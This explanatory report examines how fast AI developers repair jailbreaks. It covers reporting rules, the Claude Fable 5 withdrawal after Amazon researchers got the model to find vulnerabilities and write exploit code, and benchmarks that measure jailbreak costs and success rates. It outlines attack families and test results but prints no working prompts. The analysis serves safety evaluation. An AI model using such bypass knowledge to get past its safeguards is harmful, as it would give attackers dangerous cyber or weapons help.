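| Rule | What the developer reports | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily | Serious incidents involving the model | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
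| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

The reporting period generally starts when the developer learns of the incident or determines that one has occurred. Under the EU Code, developers should also send regular updates until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for developers that draws mainly on the Code, likewise bases the reporting deadline on severity.

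None of these rules sets a fixed deadline for repairing a safeguard. A company could report an incident on time in all three places while the jailbreak behind it still worked. Most jailbreaks reported to developers would not trigger a report under these rules, because the rules mainly cover harm that has happened or a serious loss of control or security. If a researcher shows that a model will explain how to make a weapon, and nobody has used the answer, the developer generally does not have to report it.

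The reporting deadlines may still speed up repairs indirectly, since a company that must explain an incident to a regulator will want to say it has fixed the cause. Barton-Cooper and Gleave hope that independent grading will eventually give governments a basis for mandatory repair times. These limits would need to vary by harm and allow for careful testing, because a single short limit would encourage developers to block whole subjects and accept the false positives.

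### How software flaws compare

In software security, the finder usually keeps a flaw secret for a fixed *embargo* period and may then publish, whether or not the company has repaired it. The CERT Coordination Center usually sets 45 days, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90. This deadline, which the AI bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks lack, puts pressure on the company and limits how long the finder stays silent.

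Project Zero has also published how long companies take to fix the flaws it reports. The average was 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Because these figures come from Project Zero, the companies could not shorten them by counting from a later date.

Attackers often move faster than that once a flaw is public. The security company Mandiant estimated that the average time to exploit a flaw fell from 32 days in 2021 and 2022 to five days in 2023. These figures are several years old, and attackers have since gained better tools. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* describes AI tools that find software flaws faster and more cheaply, which gives no reason to think the interval has grown.

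A 90-day software embargo would be too long a deadline for repairing a jailbreak. Software companies need time to change the program without breaking it, and their customers then have to install the new version. Attackers can study the published repair to target customers who haven't installed it. An AI developer that runs its own model can protect every user at once by changing a classifier, and it doesn't have to show anyone what it changed. Since such a change can take only days, that limit would give an attacker months of unnecessary access.

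The embargo may work better as a limit on how long a jailbreak stays secret than as a deadline for repairing it. A software repair usually removes a particular error, but a repaired classifier may still miss a reworded version of the jailbreak. A developer could reasonably be required to make its first repair within days, then have several weeks to test variants before the finder publishes a general account. Full prompts and dangerous answers could stay secret for longer.

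No leading AI developer appears to regularly publish how long it takes to fix reported jailbreaks. The repair times from Anthropic and Sangfor don't cover every serious report and its outcome. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say outsiders can't see how quickly companies respond, and the confidentiality terms prevent many people who find jailbreaks from disclosing the dates themselves.

A useful record would give the dates when the report arrived, when staff confirmed it, when the repair went live and when any later variant got through. If the record omits the arrival date, a company could leave a report unread for a month, fix the problem two days after confirming it, and publish a repair time of two days.

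## What did the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 show about the speed of repair?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, withdrew it three days later under a US government order, and restored it with a new classifier after another 19 days. Journalists and officials recorded many of the dates, so outsiders can follow this repair more closely than most, but they can't tell how long the technical work took. During the same period, Anthropic and the government were also arguing over how serious the bypass was.

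### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so its safeguards had to block the most dangerous of those abilities. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards.

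By June 11, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials and then to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the finding, and the agency replied that users could strip away Fable 5's safeguards, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

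On June 12, the government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. According to Herrera and Nolan, Anthropic could have fixed the jailbreak instead. But there was hardly time for that, since Anthropic's 2025 retraining experiment took at least 90 minutes, not counting deployment. Anthropic might have blocked all cybersecurity requests, much as it was already doing with biology, but it isn't clear that officials would have accepted this.

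The formal order, an export control, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. They were offline by about 10 p.m.

### How much of the delay was repair?

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 12 | The government imposes the controls, and Anthropic suspends both models |
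| June 15 | Anthropic's technical staff meet government researchers, and the talks end with the controls still in place |
| June 18 | Politico reports that the two sides are working on a deal |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again and cites "significant progress" on both models |
| June 27 | Other agencies have cleared Fable 5, but the Pentagon and the NSA have not |
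| June 30 | The government lifts the controls, and Anthropic announces the new classifier |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

Anthropic had the classifier ready by June 30, but its account doesn't include the dates when training started or finished. The agencies that had cleared Fable 5 by June 27, as reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), had presumably seen a working repair. If so, the last few days were spent on approval. Anthropic's 2025 response plan allowed 1 to 10 days for most adjustments to a classifier. If this repair fitted that range, it took at most 10 of the 18 days under the order, and assessment and negotiation took the rest.

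This estimate is rough because the activities overlapped. Anthropic trained the classifier while working with the government, and government researchers had to test it before approving it. Accounts also differ on when Anthropic decided the bypass needed fixing. According to The American Bazaar, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak minor and refused to repair it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. If Anthropic did wait, the disagreement over severity delayed the start of the repair as well as its approval.

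Some of the negotiation concerned issues that a classifier could not fix. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters saw the letter that lifted the controls. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He also reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

Officials decided to impose the controls within about a day of hearing from Amazon. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one. But Fable 5 returned only after several agencies agreed.

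### What the new classifier blocks

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases Fable 5 may reveal some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

That last claim matters because attackers can retry. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The failures may instead come from a few particular wordings, which would work every time for anyone who found them. In its announcement, Anthropic didn't report how many attempts the test included or how much their wording varied.

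The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, had predicted this kind of problem. After reading Amazon's report, she argued in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic did block the technique, so her first claim looks too strong if the 99% figure is right. She was right that the repair would make the model less useful to defenders, since people who fix software make many of the requests the classifier now blocks.

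Outsiders have little independent evidence about the repair. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says they agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". Some press coverage attributes these words to CAISI, but they come from Anthropic's post, and CAISI does not appear to have published its results. Even if CAISI fully shares this opinion, the same description applies to the original safeguards, which Amazon got past, so it is little evidence of how much the new classifier improved them.

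### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A small bypass may therefore get a user past the classifier without giving them access to anything dangerous.

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger, and requests become dangerous at 70. A certain disguise lowers any request's score by 20 points. If the classifier blocks everything from 60 upwards, a dangerous request that would normally score 75 scores 55 in disguise and gets through. If the developer lowers the threshold to 40, the classifier blocks that request. A harmless request that would normally score 50 still gets through in disguise with a score of 30, which is technically a bypass but does no harm. However, the lower threshold also blocks honest users' undisguised requests that score between 40 and 60. And a disguise that lowered scores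 by 40 points would still get the dangerous request through, with a score of 35.

Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" sent a user to the weaker model the day after launch. Soon after, Fable 5 answered the same question normally.

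In July, after the model's return, Anthropic published the categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are supposed to distinguish.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, or finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow in many cases, but block a large share as a safety margin |
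| Benign use | Debugging, or fixing flaws that someone has already identified | Allow, though the margin catches some of it |

A safety margin makes reports of bypasses harder to interpret. A tester who gets an answer to a blocked request has beaten the classifier, even if Anthropic blocked that kind of request only as a precaution. Without a published list of categories, neither the tester nor a government official could easily tell whether the answer was dangerous or fell within the safety margin. Publishing the list before launch might have shortened the argument in June.

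### The dispute over severity

Anthropic argued that Amazon's technique had produced nothing an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. In its tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and the work as routine defence.

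Anthropic made these comparisons itself, and they cover only what Amazon's researchers obtained. They are good evidence that the answers in the report were not very dangerous, but weaker evidence about the technique, because someone could have used it on harder targets that only a Mythos-class model can crack. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability. The NSA reportedly believed that users could remove the safeguards, but the government has published no evidence that would let outsiders check this. The exploit demonstration also does not fit well with Anthropic's description of the work as routine, since the company's own categories list exploit development as something to block.

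The independent experts who commented publicly mostly sided with Anthropic. Moussouris told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, and that the researchers had asked questions any defender might ask. CyberScoop reported that she was one of dozens of security experts who signed an open letter against the order. Anthropic had given her the report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it, so the other signatories were probably relying on descriptions of it. The signatories also wrote that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, whereas Anthropic says Mythos 5 does this better than any other model.

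Techzine, a technology news site, also judged the jailbreak minor at most, though it admitted knowing few specifics. It was more critical of Anthropic's plan for a common severity scale, because a company that helps write the industry's rules can shape them to its own advantage.

The government had concerns beyond this one technique. Lutnick's order cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) linked the order to suspicions that a group with ties to China had gained access to Mythos 5. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before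 Fable 5 was released. Senator Warner doubted that national security was the real motive, given the administration's open hostility to Anthropic.

Whatever the motive, a repair to one of Fable 5's classifiers could not resolve concerns about who was using Mythos 5. The 18 days under the order are therefore a poor measure of how long it takes to repair a jailbreak, or even to judge how severe one is. They show how long a repair can be delayed when the people who must approve it disagree with the developer about what the problem is.

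### Withdrawal as an emergency measure

Withdrawing a model stops everyone from using a bypass, even if no one has yet understood or repaired it. Fable 5 was offline about nine hours after the government's call, so Amazon's technique was usable for less than four days after launch. The repair did not reach the public until July 1, about three weeks after Anthropic learned of the technique.

Withdrawing a model disrupts all its users at once. Developers' automated work stopped partway through tasks, and companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Attackers could switch too, and Luta Security argues that they carried on with GPT-5.5 and other capable models while defenders lost their best tool. A withdrawal reduces risk only to the extent that the model offers attackers something they can't get elsewhere, so it is hard to say whether this one was justified without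 settling the dispute over severity.

Anthropic said that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is a strong argument against withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks, since every developer's safeguards have some, but a much weaker one against withdrawing a model over a universal jailbreak that unlocks abilities no other model has. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic now promises to begin preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. In June, though, Anthropic and the government disagreed about the severity, and a promise that depends on confirming it would not have made them agree any sooner.

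### After the return

Anthropic announced a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and opened the public reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Both could shorten the time before a repair begins, especially when the person who finds a jailbreak lacks Amazon's connections. Anthropic also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks quickly and to share the new safeguards for independent testing, which might let officials start judging a repair earlier. It does not appear to have published response times that would show whether any of these measures has worked.

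Most later changes loosened the safeguards. In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier, though requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. In September, it allowed users of Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits for them. Amazon's researchers had mostly got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities, so within about three months Anthropic was permitting much of the behaviour that had led to the withdrawal. In October, Anthropic (2026) expanded its programme for vetted security professionals to three levels of access, with less blocking for those who qualify.

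A change in data retention could make future bypasses harder to investigate. Anthropic had required customers to let it keep Fable 5 data for 30 days, partly so that it could study jailbreaks. With Fable 5.1, it let eligible customers choose no retention until a new system that stores the data under the customer's control becomes available. If one of those customers' accounts is misused before then, Anthropic will have fewer records to investigate.

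Amazon's technique was not the only reported way past Fable 5's safeguards. Within days of the launch, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that his post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The suspension cut the testing short, which may partly explain the drop from 91 to 11. 0DIN also benefits from publicity about jailbreaks.

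Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 when it restored the model, and none seems to have become public by December 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because people who report one to Anthropic must agree with the company on when to publish, and attackers have no reason to publish. The new classifier may also have stopped some of 0DIN's 11 jailbreaks, but Anthropic's 99% figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported.

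## How is the coverage of safeguards measured?

The *coverage* of safeguards is the share of a stated set of attacks that they handle. Anthropic's 99% figure is for one technique, and nobody could predict from it how the same classifier would do against another. A developer who claims to stop 99% of attacks tells people little without specifying which attacks are included.

| Coverage of | What a tester counts | What a high figure can hide |
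|---|---|---|
| Known techniques | Blocked attacks, among those people have already reported | A new technique may work every time |
| Unseen techniques | Blocked attacks of kinds the developer had no examples of | Real attackers may invent different ones |
| Kinds of harm | Harms for which the safeguards hold | The tester may have left out a harm |
| Languages and media | Languages, images and file types in which they hold | Classifiers are often weak in languages with little training data |
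| Products | Versions of the system that have the full safeguards | One version may run without a classifier |
| Models on the market | Models that resist the same attacks | Attackers can choose the weakest model |

GPT-5.6 Sol did very well on the first row and badly on the second. In July 2026, FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of mostly public techniques on it and found no universal jailbreak, whereas AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its tests. These results can both be right, since AISI had inside information and devised attacks for this system. But anyone who saw only one of them would have badly misjudged the system. Some tests fall between the two rows, such as RapidResponseBench, whose "unseen" attacks were altered versions of attack families the classifier had trained on.

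Coverage varies just as much between harms, as in the thirtyfold gap in jailbreaking time that Davies reported for a single model. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested whether the consumer versions of four popular chatbots available in spring 2026 would help plan a bombing or an attack on the power grid. All four refused at first but complied in under 12 hours, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*. Tests can have the same gaps as the safeguards. *FORTRESS* (2025), a set of test requests about national security and public safety, was a response to benchmarks that often neglected those subjects.

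Measured coverage also depends on which version of the product is tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the biosecurity organisation's tests of several configurations of one OpenAI model. An early version with the biology classifiers switched off rarely refused requests about evading screening, while every version with the full production safeguards refused them all. Testing only the finished product would have missed this weakness, which would matter as soon as someone got past the classifiers.

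*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research centre GovAI, concludes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models.

### What it costs to break each model

FAR.AI's leaderboard compares models by how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) began with 67 techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code collections and online forums. Attackers usually combine several techniques, and these 67 can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500.

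The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five kinds of harm: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosive; and cyber. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so each combination was first tried on eight requests per kind of harm. Those that worked on at least half were checked on 24 others, and only those that passed were run on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests for one kind of harm.

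Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 combinations. Of the 1,000 random ones, 63 were universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tester's 500 included 385 that worked on Grok and 231 that worked on Gemini. Someone choosing at random would therefore break Grok with about one combination in 16, while an experienced person would break it with about three in four.

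The researchers calculated a price per universal jailbreak by dividing what they had spent on random combinations by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. This gave $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, adds that a cyber jailbreak of Grok cost only $24. It also claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked for every kind of harm. This is overstated, because the tests found no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for biology.

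Timm and colleagues also made a stricter calculation, which discounts near-duplicates and includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. The table below shows those prices alongside the share of harmful requests sent without a jailbreak that each system blocked before the model began to answer. The shares are averages over the two halves of the request set.

| Kind of harm | Grok 4.5: price | Grok 4.5: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: price | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked | GPT-5.6 Sol: blocked |
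|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | 39% | $307 | 1% | 1% |
| Biological | over $14,200 | 82% | over $14,200 | 99% | 90% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | 6% | $393 | 0% | 11% |
| Explosives | $164 | 0% | $316 | 0% | 8% |
| Cyber | $206 | 0% | $581 | 0% | 88% |

On this calculation, Gemini costs more than $300 to break for every kind of harm. For Grok, cyber goes from the cheapest harm to the most expensive of the four for which it broke. The order of the models stays the same, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts. The prices also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

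The table suggests that some systems held partly because they blocked requests before the model saw them. Random search found no universal jailbreak of Grok or Gemini for biology, the only harm for which those systems blocked most requests at that stage. Fable 5 blocked every request for every harm at that stage. But early filtering can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol also resisted the chemical and explosives attacks, where its filter blocked very little. The model's own refusals, or checks on its answers, must have stopped those attacks. Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of work on layered safeguards at both companies, which fits this pattern.

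### What a list of public techniques leaves out

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard. To meet it, a developer needs reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that stop any known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks from reliably producing usable help with these harms. Other companies already use the necessary defences, so a model that fails has a weakness its developer could have avoided. A failing result is much more informative than a passing one, and might be useful to a government deciding what to buy.

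Timm and colleagues left *dynamic* attacks, the paper's term for automated adaptive attacks, off the list because running them against the full set would have been too expensive. They note that such attacks can work particularly well on the best-defended systems, so the test omits the attacks most likely to break the two models that passed it. The choice of attack can greatly change the measured success rate. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), people who attacked over several messages succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had reported failure rates below 10% on automated, single-message attacks.

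Developers can also train a classifier on the 67 techniques, which would raise a model's score faster than its resistance to other techniques. FAR.AI plans to revise the list periodically.

Even for the listed techniques, a test that finds no jailbreaks doesn't show that none exist. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of all combinations work. The $14,200 minimum price depends on this limit. In a space of 100 million combinations, the limit allows for up to about 300,000 working jailbreaks. Finding one at random would take a while, but an experienced attacker wouldn't search that way.

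Errors by the software that judged the answers make the results less certain. Compared with human labels on 600 examples, it wrongly reported success in only 2.3% of failed attempts, but it missed 23.6% of real successes, and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of successes with every jailbreak, one that always worked for biology would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses can't be spread that evenly, since the tester's combinations produced 10 universal biology jailbreaks on the earlier Grok 4.3. Still, the zeros for biology are less reassuring than they look. Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't affect the comparison between models. That seems right for Grok and Gemini, which had similar miss rates, but the team couldn't check it for the Claude and GPT models because the sample contained no successful jailbreaks of either.

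The leaderboard doesn't test whether models answer harmless requests, so a system that refused everything would tie for first. Without a count of false positives, a buyer can't tell how much of a model's high price comes from precise safeguards and how much from blocking whole subjects.

### From one attempt to forty

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often a single attempt succeeds. Its tests of chemical and biological misuse cover 54 models and include both single-message and multi-message attacks. Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions in which people try to bypass models' safeguards. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from inspecting them.

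Among the newest models, the safeguards on Google's Gemini 4 Neon failed in 5.7% of attempts at chemical misuse and 6.2% of attempts at biological misuse. iAfrica reports that the tracker found these safeguards weakening under sustained attack, but gives no figures. A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 5.7% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 40 attempts is about 90%.

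| Model and harm | 1 attempt (measured) | 10 attempts (calculated) | 40 attempts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7% | 44% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | 47% | 92% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, chemical | 2.3% | 21% | 61% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, biological | 3.3% | 29% | 74% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 13% | 43% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 25% | 69% |

On this assumption, even the best of these figures means only a delay for an attacker. At Astra's 1.4%, an attacker would need 164 attempts, instead of 40, for a 90% chance of success.

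Real attempts aren't independent, however. In Gray Swan's competition of November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on a group of models, an average of about 1,260 per person, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. But only 1,179 people, about one in four, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes. Some of the others probably gave up after a few messages, and some models were much harder to break than others. Skill must also have mattered, and someone who finds a working method can reuse it.

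Failures also recur on the same requests. Suppose a system fails 57% of the time on one in ten dangerous requests and never on the rest. Its average failure rate is still 5.7%, but an attacker who needs one particular answer and tries 40 times will get it only about 10% of the time, because nine in ten requests never work. An attacker who would accept any of the answers will succeed much more often.

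Other effects could make the true figure higher or lower than 90%. Attackers learn from each refusal, as the adaptive attacks in Nasr and colleagues' tests did, so their fortieth attempt may be better than their first. But 40 attempts on a forbidden subject also give the developer 40 chances to notice the account and ban it. The 90% figure is therefore a reasonable warning about low success rates per attempt, but not a forecast for any particular attacker. For a forecast, testers would have to let people keep attacking a system with account bans in force and record how many succeed by the tenth, fortieth and hundredth attempt.

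Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026) tested 15 models with single-message and multi-message attacks, and argues that the usual single-message tests systematically understate the danger from persistent attackers. It recommends a manual review of any model whose results on the two kinds of attack differ by more than 15 percentage points. Cisco sells AI security products, but the older study of human attackers supports the same conclusion.

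### An attempt to list every kind of attack

Coverage is the share of attacks in a test that a safeguard catches, and most tests use whatever attacks their designers happened to collect. Suppose a test contains 90 role-play prompts and 10 encoded ones, and a classifier catches all the role-play prompts and none of the encoded ones. Its coverage is 90%. If the test gave equal weight to each kind, the same classifier's coverage would be 50%.

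Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, try to define the denominator by classifying attacks. They wrote the paper for MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks. Their classification tree groups prompts by how they manipulate the model, not by the harm the attacker wants. It covers four broad families: direct attempts to override the rules, rewordings that keep the meaning, encoding and formatting, and prompts that combine or reorder instructions. Each prompt belongs to exactly one of the smallest categories, so that two organisations should classify the same prompt the same way.

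A benchmark built on the tree would draw attacks from all the main families, try several versions of each, and report results by category instead of as a single average. It would also run every harmful request with and without the attack. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduced an earlier benchmark based on this comparison, which the group calls the "Resilience Gap". Maple and colleagues also recommend checking the judging software separately for each category, since it may reliably recognise harmful answers in plain text but often miss encoded ones. A similar check by kind of harm revealed the high miss rate for biology in FAR.AI's tests.

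So far this is only a method, without results, and MLCommons stresses that it has not released a new benchmark. The tree covers only attacks made in a single message, and it leaves out instructions hidden in outside material and attacks that rely mainly on social deception. These limits keep the categories manageable but exclude much of what skilled attackers do.

Putting a prompt that combines four techniques into one category also loses some information about which of them worked, whereas FAR.AI could estimate how much each technique contributed. No list can include mechanisms that nobody has thought of yet, and MLCommons intends to revise the tree as attacks change. Each revision changes the denominator, so a developer's coverage could fall when a category is added, even if its safeguards stay the same. To keep the comparison fair, testers would have to report results under both the old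 and new versions.

### Estimating what nobody has reported yet

A developer can estimate how often techniques it has never seen will turn up, even though it can't count them. It can do this with the Good-Turing rule, which divides the number of techniques that have appeared exactly once by the total number of bypasses collected. If a developer has confirmed 500 bypasses, and 25 of them use a technique that appears nowhere else in the collection, the estimate is that about 5% of the next bypasses will use a technique new to the developer.

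The reason is that if we remove one of the 500 reports at random, the chance that its technique is missing from the other 499 is exactly 25 in 500. The next report to arrive is in much the same position as the removed one, as long as it comes from the same source. Because 25 is a small count, luck alone could easily move the estimate between about 3% and 7%.

The rule estimates the share of future bypasses that will use unknown techniques, not the number of those techniques. The 5% could consist of one technique that is about to become common or of a hundred rare ones. The estimate also depends on how finely the developer sorts its reports. It falls towards zero when the categories are few and broad, because hardly any of them appears only once, and rises when they are very narrow, because nearly every report looks new. Fixed categories such as those of Maple and colleagues would at least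 stop a developer from lowering its estimate by merging categories.

The larger problem is that the rule only works if the next bypasses come from the same mixture as the last ones, and attackers can change their methods. Suppose the developer retrains its classifier on the 500 reports, and it now stops 90% of attacks that use a known technique. Of the next 500 attacks that would have worked before, 475 use known techniques and 25 use new ones. About 48 of the 475 still get through, as do all 25 of the others. New techniques now make up about a third of successful bypasses, up from 5%. That share would rise further if attackers noticed that the old methods had stopped working and switched.

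The way reports arrive also distorts the estimate. When a jailbreak spreads online, hundreds of copies can fill the collection and make new techniques look rarer than they are. A bounty that pays only the first finder discourages duplicates, which makes new techniques look more common than they are. Techniques that people keep secret don't appear in the collection.

The estimate is still useful for ordinary misuse between updates, and a developer can check it easily by applying the rule to the reports it had at the end of June and then counting what share of July's bypasses were new. If the estimate was 5% and the true figure was 30%, attackers are changing methods faster than the collection suggests.

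### What a record of keeping pace would contain

All the figures above describe a system on one date or over a short period. To judge whether a developer updates its safeguards quickly enough, outsiders would need the same measurements repeated over time, and the repair times. The record below is an invented example.

| Date | Event | Fixed test: attacks blocked | Techniques first seen in the past month: attacks blocked | Harmless requests answered | Reported bypasses still open |
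|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Release | 99% | 85% | 94% | None |
| 1 April | Routine test | 99% | 60% | 94% | One, for 9 days |
| 5 April | New classifier | 99% | 92% | 89% | None |
| 1 May | New version of the model | 94% | 90% | 93% | One, for 2 days |

The fixed test shows no notable change until May, but the column for recent techniques shows that the safeguards fell behind in March. They recovered after a repair that took 13 days and lowered the share of harmless requests answered by five percentage points. In May, the new model was weaker against old techniques, which a test of only new techniques would have missed.

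Parts of such a record already exist. Timm and colleagues tested two versions of Grok about two weeks apart. On the newer version, the tester's combinations no longer produced any universal biology jailbreaks, but they worked about as well or better for every other harm. An overall score could have hidden both changes.

A system can also change without a new version. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a test that the organisation now repeats regularly, using 542 biology prompts that range from harmless to extremely dangerous. Between 6 October and 5 November 2026, most models from ten developers changed little. But in early November, one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to answering about 57%, so a report published at launch would have been badly out of date.

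Repair dates are the scarcest part of the record, but SecureBio gives some for GPT-6.2 Astra. It sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated configurations on 6 November. The updated version without classifiers refused every request on the screening task. If the preliminary findings included the weakness on this task, OpenAI repaired it within a week, 11 days before the model's public release.

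## How fast must repair be, and when is no speed enough?

OpenAI apparently took a week to fix GPT-6.2 Astra. Whether that would be fast enough for a bypass in a public model depends on how often bypasses appear, how long they go unnoticed and how long an attacker needs one to keep working. A simple mathematical model shows how these factors combine. Its numbers are illustrative because no leading developer appears to publish the necessary rates.

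### Two bypasses a month

Suppose an average of λ (lambda) serious bypasses appear each day, and each stays open for an average of *W* days. The average number open at any moment is then λ*W*. If bypasses appear at random and independently, the chance that none is open is exp(−λ*W*), or *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power −λ*W*, so the chance that at least one is open is 1 − exp(−λ*W*). This formula allows for overlaps, unlike the simple multiplication in the earlier examples, but it ignores that techniques can spread from person to person.

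The table assumes two new bypasses every 30 days.

| Average time open | Average number open | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|---|
| 25 days | 1.67 | 81% |
| 10 days | 0.67 | 49% |
| 5 days | 0.33 | 28% |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 6% |
| 0.77 days | 0.05 | 5% |

To keep the chance below 5%, the developer has to close the average bypass in under about 18 hours (0.8 days). Sangfor's 16-hour update would be fast enough only if staff learned of each bypass within about two hours of its discovery. Anthropic's less demanding forecast of one day in 5 to 10 means closing the average bypass in 1.6 to 3.3 days at this rate.

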